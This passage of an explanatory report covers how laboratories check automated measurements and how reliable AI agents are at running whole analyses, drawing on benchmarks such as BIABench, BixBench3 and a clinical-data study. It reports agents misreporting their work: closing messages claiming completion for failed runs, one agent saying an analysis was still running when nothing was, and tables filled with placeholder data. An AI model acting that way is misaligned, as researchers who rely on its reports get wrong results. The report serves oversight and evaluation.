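where s_e is the standard deviation of the errors, n the number of audited fields, s_f the standard deviation of the software's counts and N the number of fields it counted. In the example this is 1.96 × √(64/25 + 225/500), or 3.4. The new interval is wider than the old one because it includes the uncertainty about the software's error, but it is centred on the right number.

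If the laboratory had used only its 25 hand counts, and these also had a standard deviation of 15, the interval would have been ±5.9. Reaching ±3.4 would have taken about 75 hand counts, so using the biased software saved two thirds of the counting. This worked because the software's errors were fairly constant, and the width of the corrected interval depends on how much the errors vary, not on how large they are. If the errors had a standard deviation of 20, the corrected interval would be about ±8, wider than the interval from the hand counts alone.

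Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on datasets for which they knew the true answers. To show that more than 20% of galaxies have spiral arms, they needed 189 human labels with an image classifier and 449 without one. To show that the Amazon had lost forest, they needed 21 labelled parcels of land instead of 35. In every application they tried, the interval calculated from uncorrected predictions missed the true value.

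*PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) points out that survey statisticians published the same formula for a mean in 1976. They had information that was easy to collect for everyone in a population and information that was harder to collect for only a few, like a laboratory with 500 automated counts and 25 manual ones.

### Why each condition needs its own correction

If the laboratory also audits 25 control fields and finds an average error of zero, with the same spread as before, the corrected difference between the groups is 0 ± 4.8 cells. Without the audit, it would have reported a loss of 16.7 ± 1.9.

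It might be tempting to pool all 50 audited fields and calculate one correction. The average error would then be −8.35, so the laboratory would add 8.35 to both groups:

| | Control | Treated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software's mean | 100.0 | 83.3 | 16.7 |
| After one pooled correction | 108.4 | 91.7 | 16.7 |
| After separate corrections | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0 |

The pooled correction makes the control count wrong and leaves the false drug effect unchanged. Mozer shows that the remaining bias always equals the difference between the groups' average errors, and that auditing more fields does not reduce that bias.

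Separate corrections need enough audited fields in each group. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) provides formulas for planning how many. As a rule of thumb, using the software reduces the number of reference measurements needed by a share equal to the R² between its values and the true ones, so an R² of 0.5 halves the number needed. R² does not reveal bias, as the limpet shells showed, but the audit removes the bias, so the software only has to track the variation between fields.

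In the crowded-cell example, R² is about 0.74. Suppose the drug really did change the count by 5 cells per field, and the laboratory wants an 80% chance of detecting this. According to the formulas of Chen and colleagues, the laboratory would need 47 audited fields per group if the software has counted 500 fields in each group. With hand counts alone, it would need 142 fields per group.

### When the correction fails

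The corrected mean estimates whatever the reference method measures. If people overlook 5 of every 100 crowded nuclei, they count 95 per field, and the software's error appears to be −11.7 instead of −16.7. The corrected mean is then 95.0 ± 3.4, which excludes the true value of 100. Counting more fields by hand would only narrow the interval around 95.

Choosing convenient fields causes a similar problem. If the person counting avoids the most crowded fields, the average error might be only −10, and the laboratory would report a corrected mean of 93.3 and a false loss of 7%. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this problem in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, using house prices predicted from satellite images. When they made expensive houses 2, 5 or 10 times as likely to enter the labelled sample, every method they tried gave biased results, including the one that used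 only the true prices.

The audited fields must also be new to the software. Laboratories often improve a model by training it further on some of their own images, and it will usually make smaller errors on those images than on the rest. In one test, Song and colleagues trained a model on 2,000 labelled houses and reused 1,000 of them to correct its predictions. For three of the four quantities they estimated, their 90% intervals contained the true value only about half the time. When they used different houses for training and correction, the figure rose to about 90%.

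A laboratory can sometimes use an audit from one experiment to correct measurements in another. Angelopoulos and colleagues used hand-labelled plankton images from 2013 to correct automated counts from 2014. They could not simply subtract the average error from 2013 because the proportions of plankton and debris had changed. Instead, they used the 2013 images to estimate how often the classifier mistook plankton for debris and debris for plankton, then used those rates to estimate the true proportions from the 2014 counts. The corrected interval contained the true count. This method works only if plankton and debris each look the same in both years. A drug that changes the appearance of cells breaks that condition, so a laboratory can't use control images to correct measurements of treated cells.

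Finally, the method corrects an average but not the individual rows of the spreadsheet. In the treated fields, about 15 rows per field still describe merged pairs. The laboratory could correct the average nuclear area in the same way by auditing areas as well as counts. To find out which individual cells have double the DNA, it has to segment the images again and audit the new outlines on fresh fields.

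### Choosing which images to audit

The sample doesn't have to give every image the same chance of selection, as long as the laboratory knows each image's chance and allows for it. This helps when the objects are rare, because most images chosen purely at random would be empty. Perez, Maji and Sheldon (2023), in *DISCount*, choose images with a probability proportional to the number of objects the software found in them. People then count the objects in the chosen images, and the corrected total is

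software's total × average of (true count / software's count).

The software counts 41,650 nuclei in the 500 treated fields. If the true count averages 1.2 times the software's count in the chosen fields, the corrected total is about 50,000, or 100 per field. A field where the software found no nuclei would have no chance of being chosen, so Perez and colleagues suggest adding a small amount to every count before the fields are chosen.

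In tests on birds in weather radar images and on buildings damaged by a tsunami, the method needed 9 to 12 times less labelling than checking images purely at random. The bird detector was poor, and people in an earlier project had spent 184 hours checking its nearly 64,000 detections.

A laboratory can also divide each condition into groups of similar images, such as sparse and dense fields, and audit each group separately. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) develops this approach for software whose bias or noise differs between groups. On real data, stratifying gave narrower confidence intervals than applying a single correction to all groups. The approach would suit cell counting, where dense fields cause most of the errors.

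### Checks that need no hand counts

Some checks use specimens whose content the laboratory already knows. In a photograph of an empty dish, any cell the software reports is a false positive. Plastic beads of known diameter test whether the software measures size correctly. Diluting a sample to half its concentration should halve the count, and a count that falls only from 100 to 55 suggests the software is also counting something other than cells. However, software that misses 20% of cells at every density would pass the dilution test, and beads do not crowd together or change shape as cells do.

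A laboratory can also measure the same thing with a different physical method. The second method should not share the suspected fault, and its result should differ depending on which explanation is true. In the crowded-cell example, measuring the total DNA in each dish would not show whether the software had merged nuclei or the drug had left fewer cells with twice the DNA, because the total could be much the same in both cases. Detaching the cells and passing them one at a time through a laser in a flow cytometer would be more informative, if they don't stick together.

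Checking for impossible combinations of markers takes almost no extra work and can reveal merged cells and misattributed signals. B cells that appeared to contain T cell genes were one of the clues to contamination in the lung tumour data. But this check misses every merger between two cells of the same type. If two types make up shares a and b of the cells and are mixed at random, a fraction 2ab of the merged pairs contain one of each. That is half of the mergers when the types are equally common, but only 18% when the split is 90 to 10.

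A laboratory that grows its own cells can estimate how often its pipeline merges two cells into one object by labelling half of the cells red and half green, mixing them, and counting the objects that appear to be both colours. If 15 of the objects in a field are merged pairs, about 7 or 8 should show both colours, so doubling the two-colour count estimates the total. Cells of the same colour tend to stay together as they divide, so the estimate will probably be too low unless the laboratory takes the pictures soon after mixing.

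### Planting false answers

Protein researchers have developed a stricter test for software that identifies things by matching them to a list. A mass spectrometer measures the masses of peptides (short pieces of protein) and their fragments, and software matches the measurements to a database of known peptides. The software also estimates its false discovery rate, the expected share of reported matches that are wrong, which users commonly limit to 1%.

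*Assessment of false discovery rate control in tandem mass spectrometry analysis* (Wen, Freestone and colleagues, 2025) tested such claims by adding to the database peptides that could not be in the sample. Any added peptide that the software reported was a mistake. The added peptides had the shuffled sequences of real ones, and the software could not distinguish the two.

The number of planted peptides reported is only part of the total error, because the software can also wrongly report a peptide from the original database. Let E be the number of planted peptides reported, T the number of original ones reported, and r the number of planted peptides in the database for each original one. Then

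lower estimate of the error rate = E / (T + E)

upper estimate of the error rate = E × (1 + 1/r) / (T + E).

The extra 1/r accounts for wrong matches to original peptides. If r is 1, wrong matches should involve original peptides about as often as planted ones. If the software then reports 9,850 original peptides and 150 planted ones, the error rate is between 1.5% and 3%, so a claim of 1% is false. With 70 planted peptides among 10,000 matches, the range would be 0.7% to 1.4%, and the test would be inconclusive.

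Researchers had often misread such tests. Of 17 published studies that Wen and colleagues reviewed, only three used the method correctly. Several concluded that the software worked because the lower estimate was below 1%, but that estimate can only show that software fails.

Wen and colleagues then tested three widely used programs on up to ten datasets. The data came from a technique that fragments many peptides at once, which makes the measurements harder to interpret. These are the estimated error rates for whole proteins when the programs claimed 1%:

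| Program | One human dataset | Single cells | Datasets in which the program exceeded 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIA-NN | 2.1–2.6% | 2.0–3.5% | 7 of 10 |
| Spectronaut | 2.0–3.0% | 3.0–5.6% | 10 of 10 |
| EncyclopeDIA | 6.7–9.1% | Not tested | 4 of 4 |

Pairing each real peptide with its own shuffled version improved the ranges in the table by giving a tighter upper estimate than the simple formula. The programs did better on individual peptides, where most results were inconclusive and only the single-cell data showed a clear failure. On those data, DIA-NN reported up to 48% more discoveries than it would have at a true error rate of 1%. Such excess can also distort comparisons between programs, because a program that accepts more false matches reports more discoveries and looks more sensitive.

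Other researchers have objected that the test can be circular. Many programs estimate their own error rate with shuffled peptides, so planting more shuffled peptides may repeat any flaw in that approach. Wen and colleagues partly accept this objection, but answer that the lower estimate requires only that the planted peptides be absent from the sample. The test therefore provides stronger evidence when it shows that a program fails than when it suggests that one works. They also checked the method on a laboratory mixture of 18 known proteins by adding a much larger set of castor bean peptides to the database. The error rate estimated from shuffled peptides closely matched the rate calculated by also counting every castor bean match as false.

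Testing software with planted false answers is becoming more common in protein research. *ProjDIA* (2026) describes a test in which new software searched data from human cells against a list that included *E. coli* and yeast peptides. The A-Lab's developers could have run a similar test by adding crystal structures that the ingredients could not form to the software's list and counting how often it chose one. In the cancer microbiome study, implausible microbes such as the shrimp virus accidentally served as false answers of this kind. The test does not detect real items that the software misses, and it may underestimate confusion between very similar items, because a shuffled peptide resembles a real one less closely than a related peptide does.

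### Asking several models

Disagreement between networks can flag doubtful microscope images, as it did for medical scans. Griebel, Segebarth and colleagues (2021), in *Deep-learning in the bioimaging wild*, built this into a program called deepflash2. It trains five networks, averages their outputs and gives each image an uncertainty score. A biologist can then review the most uncertain images first.

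The ranking was tested on 320 images of brain tissue. Of these, 264 resembled the training images, 32 had a different stain, and 24 had the usual stain but contained unfamiliar structures such as blood vessels. The 32 images with the different stain took the first 32 places. Most of the 24 images with unfamiliar structures were in the first 150, where a random order would have put about 11 of them. The score was therefore excellent at finding images that did not belong in the study, but much less efficient at finding ordinary images that contained unfamiliar structures.

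All five networks learned from the same consensus of expert labels, so they can share its mistakes. Griebel and colleagues mention that forming such a consensus can merge two neighbouring cells, and they corrected these mistakes in their test images. Suppose each network is wrong about 10% of cells. All five would be wrong about the same cell only once in 100,000 cells if their errors were independent, but once in ten if they had all learned the same mistakes.

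*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) proposes a correction for studies in which reference labels are too difficult or expensive to obtain. The method combines several imperfect measurements instead. Because these measurements may share a bias, a correction of this kind has to rely on assumptions about how their errors are related.

### What each check catches and costs

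| Check | Finds | Can miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random audit | Any common error that the reference method avoids, and its size in each condition | Rare errors, and faults in the reference method | Skilled work for every study |
| Specimens of known content | Wrong scale, and false detections in blanks | Errors that occur only in real samples | Extra specimens |
| Second physical method | Errors specific to the images or software | Damage to the sample before either measurement | Another instrument and more material |
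| Impossible markers | Mergers and stray signals between cell types | The same faults within one cell type | Very little, if the stains are already there |
| Planted false answers | False identifications | Real items that the software overlooks | Computer time |
| Several models | Unusual images and unstable results | Mistakes that all the models learned | Training and running more models |

The quicker checks are good at showing that something is wrong, and a laboratory can run most of them on every image. They seldom show how large the error is in each condition, which a laboratory must know before it can correct a comparison. Measuring the error in the crowded-cell example would mean counting 25 fields in each group by hand, or about 5,000 nuclei, which takes less than an hour and a half at one nucleus per second. Outlining the nuclei by hand to check their areas would take far longer,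 so a laboratory might audit counts in every study and areas only when its conclusion depends on them.

An audit covers only the software version, settings and type of sample tested, whether a person or an AI agent ran the analysis. After an update like the one to Cellpose in June 2026, the laboratory can compare the new version's output with its old hand counts, provided that nobody has used the hand-counted fields to train or tune that version. The comparison takes only minutes of computer time.

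## How reliable are AI agents that run a whole image analysis?

An AI agent usually measures images with the same programs that people use, so it can make any of the errors described so far. It also decides which program to run, which settings to use, which objects to discard and which numbers to report. Any of these decisions can produce a wrong result without stopping the analysis.

*BIABench* (Pan, Panzeri and colleagues, September 2026) tests how well agents handle a whole image analysis. It consists of 16 tasks rebuilt from published biological studies. For each task, the agent receives a study's raw images and a short request in a biologist's words. It chooses its own tools and must produce specific files, such as cell outlines or a table of measurements, without looking up the original study. The tasks range from outlining nuclei in stained tissue to tracking every bacterium in a growing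 colony through 800 frames of film.

Each agent combines a language model with a harness, the software that gives the model its instructions, runs the code it writes and returns the output to it. Pan and colleagues first tested six harnesses with one model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Code, Codex and DeepSeek Harness are general-purpose coding tools, while Biomni, Agentic-J and CopilotJ are made for biology. The researchers then tried other models in Claude Code and DeepSeek Harness, for a total of 13 combinations. They ran each combination three times on every task.

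Every run received two scores. The outcome score, from 0 to 1, compares the agent's files with the published results, using overlap for outlines, for example, and the size of the error for counts. A run that does not deliver the required files scores 0. The process score describes how the agent worked. Another AI model, Claude Sonnet 5, acts as a judge. It reads the agent's code, logs, report and figures and goes through 49 to 75 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent measured brightness on the raw images. Then

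process score = weight of the items passed / weight of all the items the judge could decide,

where a critical item has a weight of 3, a major one 2 and a minor one 1.

### Routine tasks and hard ones

These are the average scores of the six agents on GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Agent | Outcome, all tasks | Outcome, two-dimensional images and films | Outcome, three-dimensional images and films | Process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
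| Claude Code | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.79 |
| Codex | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.39 | 0.82 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.77 |
| Biomni | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.34 | 0.77 |
| Agentic-J | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.87 |
| CopilotJ | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.74 |

The top score was 0.65, which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 equalled in DeepSeek Harness. The agents made for biology had no overall advantage, and a general-purpose agent won or tied on 14 of the 16 tasks. Pan and colleagues point out that some of the biology agents are meant to work alongside a person, not alone.

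The agents did well on routine two-dimensional work. On three of the easier tasks (counting cells, outlining cells and their nuclei, and measuring how far a protein moves into the nucleus), the best agent scored between 0.85 and 0.96 and none scored below 0.56. On the two hardest tasks, the best scores with GPT-5.6 Sol were 0.19 and 0.05, and no combination of model and instructions scored above 0.25 on either.

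Agents can do well on images with a third dimension or a time axis. With Opus 5, both harnesses scored 0.84 on outlining cells in three-dimensional images of zebrafish and 0.97 on tracking the bacteria. The two hardest tasks require a chain of measurements, in which an early mistake probably spoils every later step. In one, the agent has to outline two newly formed nuclei at well over 200 time points, find the moment when the chromosomes separate, and measure how quickly a protein gathers in two regions of each nucleus's envelope.

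Giving the agents more detailed instructions raised their mean score by 0.01 at most. The instructions were protocols that an expert wrote for each task, with a recommended sequence of steps and hints about settings. But scores on individual tasks changed a great deal. With DeepSeek's V4-Flash model, the protocols raised the bacterial tracking score from 0.32 to 0.94 and lowered the cell counting score from 0.83 to 0.42.

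Some of those changes may be due to chance, because the same agent often got very different scores on the same task with the same instructions. Scores from the three runs differed by more than 0.2 in 40% of agent–task pairs. Differences between runs accounted for six times as much of the variation in scores as the choice of agent. When only the best of each agent's three runs is counted, five of the six agents score within 0.04 of each other, but a laboratory with new images cannot know which run was best.

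### Good procedure and wrong results

A laboratory with new images has no published answer to compare against, so it can usually inspect only how the agent worked. Pan and colleagues therefore checked whether runs with good process scores also had good outcomes. Over 282 runs, the correlation between the two scores was 0.29, so process scores accounted for about 8% of the variation in outcomes (0.29² ≈ 0.08). Much of this correlation came from runs with outcomes close to zero. Without those runs, it was 0.09, and process scores accounted for less than 1% of the variation.

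To check whether the AI judge had scored the runs inaccurately, a cell biologist on the team answered the same questions for 20 of them without seeing the judge's answers. The two agreed on 87% of the items that both could decide, and the biologist's process scores predicted the outcomes no better than the judge's. Their correlation with the outcomes was −0.03, with a 95% interval from −0.48 to 0.31, so a modest relationship is still possible. Still, five of the 20 runs had outcomes below 0.1, and the biologist gave all five process scores between 0.74 and 0.82.

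The questions help explain this. One is whether the agent chose an algorithm that can separate touching objects, so an agent can pass by running Cellpose even if Cellpose then merges half of the nuclei. According to the biologist, the runs failed only 4% of the critical items, and many of their most frequent failures were in presentation, such as a missing figure legend.

Other frequent failures could well affect a measurement. In 16 of 17 runs, the agent did not check for saturated pixels, which are at the maximum brightness the image can record and so cannot show any further increase. In 13 of 19, it used fixed default settings instead of estimating them from the images. The AI judge agreed with the biologist about the default settings in only a quarter of the runs where both gave a verdict. Pan and colleagues write that the judge tends to give credit for such choices based on the agent's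 own account.

The correlations pool 16 tasks with different outcome measures and very different levels of difficulty, so they could hide a benefit within individual tasks, where a process score might help someone choose between several runs. But the score gave little warning that a task was beyond the agent, which is when a laboratory most needs a warning.

Running time was no better as a guide to quality. When an agent's three runs on a task had clearly different scores, the longest run scored best in 20 of 70 cases, compared with about 23 expected by chance. The agents' closing messages were an even worse guide. Claude Code, Codex and Biomni, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, delivered files that scored below 0.1 in 11 runs, and in 10 of these the agent's closing message claimed that the work was complete.

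### Three failed runs

Pan and colleagues describe three runs in detail, all with process scores of 0.71 or more and outcome scores of 0.02 or less. Two of them involve a task from a study of brain tumours. A protein found in these tumours forms bright droplets, called puncta, inside the nucleus. The agent has to count the puncta in each nucleus in 27 three-dimensional images of cells that carry either the ordinary (wild-type) protein or one of two mutants.

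CopilotJ worked through all 27 images in Fiji, a widely used image analysis program, and saved a picture of each one with outlines drawn on top. Its final validation step counted 1,609 nuclei, and its report gave the same number. But the table it delivered contained only 266, while the published analysis had found 2,062. The validation step had counted objects in a different intermediate result from the one the agent saved, and the agent never compared the two.

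| Puncta per nucleus | Wild type | 3DBD mutant | Double mutant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published analysis | 36 | 23 | 12 |
| CopilotJ | 94 | 199 | 29 |
| CopilotJ's figure divided by the published one | 2.6 | 8.7 | 2.4 |

According to CopilotJ's table, the 3DBD mutant forms about twice as many puncta as the wild type. In the published analysis it forms about a third fewer, so the agent's result reverses the biological conclusion. CopilotJ found few nuclei, with large volumes, which suggests that it merged neighbouring ones. A merged object includes the puncta of every nucleus in it, which would explain why the counts are too high in all three groups. The excess is much larger for one mutant than for the other two groups, which makes this a differential error. The merged nuclei are visible in the 27 pictures the agent saved, but it did not look at them.

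Codex did the same task with a more careful pipeline and found 1,572 nuclei. It used Cellpose to outline them and accepted a bright spot as a punctum only if it met fixed limits on size and brightness. Codex set these limits once and never checked them against the images. The limits accepted isolated droplets but excluded the dense clusters that contain most of the puncta, so Codex reported an average of 1.2 puncta per wild-type nucleus instead of 36.

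Although this count is thirty times too low, it would be harder to catch than CopilotJ's. Codex put the three forms of the protein in the right order, and its counts for individual images correlated at 0.85 with the published ones. As with the limpet measurements, a high correlation did not mean the scale was right. Codex also overstated the size of the effect, reporting a reduction of about 91% in the double mutant when the published averages imply 67%. Its outcome score of 0.02 therefore seems harsh only if a laboratory just wants to know which mutant forms fewer puncta.

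DeepSeek Harness failed on one of the easy tasks, measuring how far a protein moves into the nucleus in 96 small wells of cells. In about three minutes, the agent wrote a 211-line program for the whole analysis and produced a preview image. It then ended its turn by saying that the analysis was still running and that it would continue automatically. But the harness had exited and nothing was running, so the required table never appeared. The AI judge read the program and gave the run a process score of 0.80. Anyone who looks for the table will find it missing, so the error is not quite silent, but the message could lead them to wait before looking.

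### How far to trust the outcome scores

BIABench scores agents against published results, which can be wrong. An agent that avoided a mistake in the original study would lose points. One task, on cells infected with the virus that causes COVID-19, may have this problem. The agent measures how much a viral protein overlaps with a structure in the cell and compares successive stages of infection. Matching the study on which of the three comparisons were statistically significant earns up to 0.7 points, and getting the direction of change right earns the other 0.3.

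Of the seven combinations that used a model other than GPT-5.6 Sol, five averaged 0.77 on this task. An answer gets this score if it has the right direction but disagrees with the study about whether one comparison is significant (0.7 × 2/3 + 0.3 ≈ 0.77). Perhaps four models made the same mistake, or the published pattern may depend on the choice of statistical test.

An agent can also score well on routine images when its measurements are biased. The protein movement task has no reference table, so its score depends on whether the measured ratio rises with the dose, agrees between repeated wells and differs between treated and untreated cells. An agent that doubled every ratio should get the same score. The two easy outlining tasks are scored by pixel overlap, which barely changes when some neighbouring nuclei are merged into one outline.

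The benchmark also does not show how the agents compare with people. Pan and colleagues assume that human experts could score almost perfectly, but they did not test any. Experts who analyse the same images from scratch can disagree substantially, as the neuroscientists who marked cFOS nuclei did.

The researchers also had a stake in one of the agents, since all eight co-wrote the paper that describes it, *Agentic-J* (Johanns, Moor and colleagues, 2026). This does not seem to have biased the results, because Agentic-J came fifth of the six agents on outcomes. It had the highest process score, though, so a laboratory that chose an agent by its working methods would have picked one of the less accurate ones.

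Every model ran at medium reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much it reasons before acting. A higher setting might have produced better results. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the median run took between 7 and 32 minutes, depending on the agent, well under the four-hour limit.

### Reproducing whole studies

*BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, August 2026) did use the highest effort settings. It gave 13 models the raw data from 20 published studies, most of them about gene activity, and asked for 138 of the tables and other files that the original researchers had produced. GPT-5.6 Sol came first with a score of 0.48, and three other models were within 0.02 of it. The average attempt took 6.8 hours and cost $43. The agents were therefore unreliable even at maximum effort, but the tasks differ too much from those in BIABench to show what difference effort alone makes.

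The agents had less freedom here, because the instructions specified the tools, settings and filters. They still struggled with large datasets, averaging 0.10 on studies with more than 100 gigabytes of raw data. An AI judge found that the lowest-scoring attempts were more likely than others to stop early, repeat a failing step, or contain synthetic or placeholder data. Placeholder data could easily cause a silent error, since a table of invented numbers can have the right format.

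The score of 0.48 probably understates how much of the work was usable. Koch and colleagues score a table by multiplying separate measures of agreement, and it passes if the product is at least 0.80. A table whose rows, columns and values each agree at 0.92 gets 0.92³ = 0.78, and fails. They had experts rate 25 of the agents' files and set the threshold at the average score of those that had kept their main biological meaning. If the scores of such files are spread evenly around that average, about half of them would fail. Formatting mistakes also lower the score, and they brought Claude Opus 5 down to 0.41.

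Koch and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark inherits any errors in the original papers. Evidence from an earlier benchmark, BixBench, suggests that such errors can matter a lot. Phylo's *Evaluating AI Agents in Biology* (2026) reports that some of BixBench's reference answers were wrong. In some cases, the reference analysis used a standard program for comparing gene activity, which expects raw counts, on data that were already normalised. Other questions were too vague to have a single answer.

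Phylo corrected or removed the faulty questions to produce a set of 50, and all four agents it tested did much better on this set than on the full benchmark. Claude Code rose from 39.5% to 65.3%, and Phylo's own product, Biomni Lab, from 52.2% to 88.7%. Phylo had a commercial interest in the result and decided which questions to change, and the 50 questions may also be easier than the rest. Even so, increases this large suggest that faulty questions caused a good part of the agents' apparent error rate.

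Phylo's *BiomniBench* addresses this problem by grading how agents carry out 100 data analysis tasks instead of grading their final results. Qu, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent can reach the right answer by chance or from memory, and that a valid analysis looks wrong if it differs from the reference. The agents reliably based their claims on real sources but were weak at choosing methods and interpreting results. The harness had a large effect, as it did in BIABench, and changing it moved the scores by more than the gap between successive generations of models.

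Grading an agent's work may predict correctness better when the checklist is specific to the task. BIABench's correlations were weak, but its questions come from a single list of 105, and most of them would suit many different studies. BiomniBench has a separate checklist for each task, which an original author or a specialist helped to write. Phylo gives the example of checking that the agent selected the right treatment group and time point. A mistake there changes the answer directly, while a missing scale bar does not. Scoring the same runs with both kinds of checklist would test this.

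### The same mistake in run after run

*AI agents fail at independent clinical data analysis* (Yesil, October 2026) reported that an agent had made identical silent coding errors in independent runs. Its source, *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2026), supports that claim. Yesil's headline goes further than the evidence, because the study tested one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on one dataset, and some of the model's estimates were almost identical to the correct ones.

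The data come from 7,802 eyes treated for macular degeneration at a London hospital. One question was how long the eyes took to reach good vision, defined as reading at least 70 letters on a standard chart. The original analysis of this question included 5,978 eyes. When the agent had to plan the analysis itself, all six runs in two of its three operating modes included only 5,794. Wu and colleagues traced the 184 missing eyes to a strict inequality, meaning a condition that used "more than" where it should have used "at least" or made a similar error.

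A researcher who repeated the analysis to check the result would have got 5,794 each time and trusted the number more. Large differences between runs, like those in BIABench, can at least alert someone who runs an agent twice to a problem. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence that the result is correct, as was agreement between neural networks trained on the same labels.

The missing eyes had little effect on the result in this case. Five of the six runs estimated that each extra letter of vision at the start multiplied the rate of reaching the target by 1.075. Over five letters, that is a factor of 1.075⁵ = 1.44, close to the original study's 1.43.

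When the investigators supplied a detailed plan, the agent got the number of eyes right in seven of the eight runs that finished. But it repeatedly included the number of injections each eye had received in the statistical model, even though the plan said not to and explained why. In four of the runs, the estimated benefit of five extra letters at the start fell from 43% to between 22% and 26%.

One of those four runs had other errors too. The agent used Python instead of R and cut the patients' follow-up into 83,088 intervals, compared with 35,949 in the original analysis. This raised the model's concordance, a measure of how often it ranks two cases in the right order, from 0.749 to 0.867. A reader would have taken that as a sign of an unusually good model. The agent also reversed the direction of another finding, writing in its summary that better starting vision was "paradoxically" linked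 to a shorter period of good vision.

The agent's good plans did not always lead to good code. Two of its best plans led to some of its worst analyses, and its least specific plan led to the correct number of eyes, though with only nine plans this could be chance. Good process scores did not always come with good outcomes in BIABench either.

Wu and colleagues also found faults in the original analysis. Several variables violated an assumption of its statistical model, and it treated measurements from the same patient as independent. The agent used the same flawed model without testing it, so its results agreed with the reference partly because both relied on that model. When the researchers later told it to run diagnostic checks, it did so in 17 of 18 runs.

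### Newer models

Developers have released stronger models since these tests. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports index scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are newer still.

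The newest models may do considerably better on BIABench than its published scores suggest. In DeepSeek Harness, the average outcome rose from 0.52 with V4-Flash to 0.58 with GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.65 with Opus 5. The gains were uneven, and on the puncta task the score rose only from 0.00 with V4-Flash to 0.10 with Opus 5.

Epoch AI has also tested recent models on its own staff's work, such as planning research projects. These tasks are not image analysis, but people grade the results as they would a human colleague's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the leading models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that Fable 5.2 scored 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index.

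None of the six models in the November test met the standard for an employee on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to rely on their first attempt, as Codex did when it set its limits for puncta and never checked them. Hong also found that the models preferred their own output to better work by people, so asking an agent to review its own analysis may not reveal many of its errors.

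## How can people oversee AI research assistants whose results they rarely check?

Most of the agents that Pan and colleagues tested on microscope images finished a typical analysis in under half an hour. Suppose an agent takes 20 minutes per analysis and a person needs two hours to check each result properly. In an eight-hour day, the agent would complete 24 analyses, which would take the person six working days to check. Robotic laboratories make the backlog longer. According to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*, the A-Lab now works through experiments about 100 times as fast as a human researcher, but people still have to verify and interpret the results.

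Checking may not get much easier as agents take on harder work. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026), which deals with fundamental physics, argues that verifying an agent's workflow becomes as hard as writing it by hand once the analysis is complex enough.

### How researchers say they check

Some of the best recent evidence on checking comes from *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026). The paper is based on an analysis of 506 written accounts from a survey in the summer of 2025, nearly all by researchers in the United States. Each respondent described one task they had used an AI tool for and how they had decided the output was acceptable. Many mentioned more than one method.

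| What the respondent did | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Ran the code | 52.8% |
| Looked at the output | 22.5% |
| Read the code | 19.4% |
| Looked at a plot | 16.2% |
| Compared the output with an earlier result | 7.5% |
| Ran automated tests | 2.8% |
| Asked a colleague or other expert | 2.0% |

Running the code exposes crashes but not silent errors. Comparing the output with a trusted earlier result is much more likely to expose a silent error, but few respondents mentioned this check. Their confidence in their own checking had no reliable connection to the methods they used and was more closely related to how much they trusted the tool and themselves.

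Respondents may have checked more than they wrote down. Most of them used ChatGPT for a particular piece of code, and only 1.4% named Claude Code, an agent, as their main tool. The survey therefore doesn't show how often people check an agent's whole analysis, which takes more work than checking a few lines of code.

### Automation bias

People who do check may still accept a wrong answer because a machine gave it, a tendency called automation bias. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested for it in 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years of experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they assessed the same images again, with an AI's prediction on the screen. The AI was a real cell detector that was highly accurate on about half of the images and made many mistakes on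 the others, including some that differed from its training data.

Rosbach and colleagues called an estimate correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum share of tumour cells for one kind of DNA test. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI (7%), an expert who had been right without AI switched to the wrong side, following a wrong prediction. Correct predictions led experts to switch from the wrong side to the right one in 29 estimates. The AI still helped on average, as the typical distance from the true percentage fell from 14.4 points to 12.0.

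The 7% probably understates the risk when a prediction is wrong, because the 560 estimates include many for which the AI was right. If the AI had been wrong in 140 of them, for example, the 38 changes would mean that the experts followed it into error in 27% of those cases. But no group repeated the task without AI, so some of the changes may be ordinary inconsistency between two attempts.

The experts also moved part of the way towards the AI's number. When the prediction was 20 points higher, their final estimate was about 9 points higher. Half of the estimates had a 10-second limit, which made the experts rely on the AI more. The limit did not make harmful changes more frequent, but the resulting estimates were 28 points from the truth on average, compared with 19 points without a limit. Experts with more years of experience relied on the AI less.

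This pull towards the machine's number could bias an audit. In the crowded-cell example, the software counts 83 nuclei in a treated field that holds 100. If the person checking it sees that number first and gives it a weight of 44%, roughly as the pathologists did, they will record about 93. The audit then finds an error of 10 nuclei instead of 17, and after correction the laboratory still reports that the drug killed 7% of the cells. Counting nuclei one by one should be less vulnerable to this than judging a percentage at a glance, but hiding the software's count from the checker takes almost no effort.

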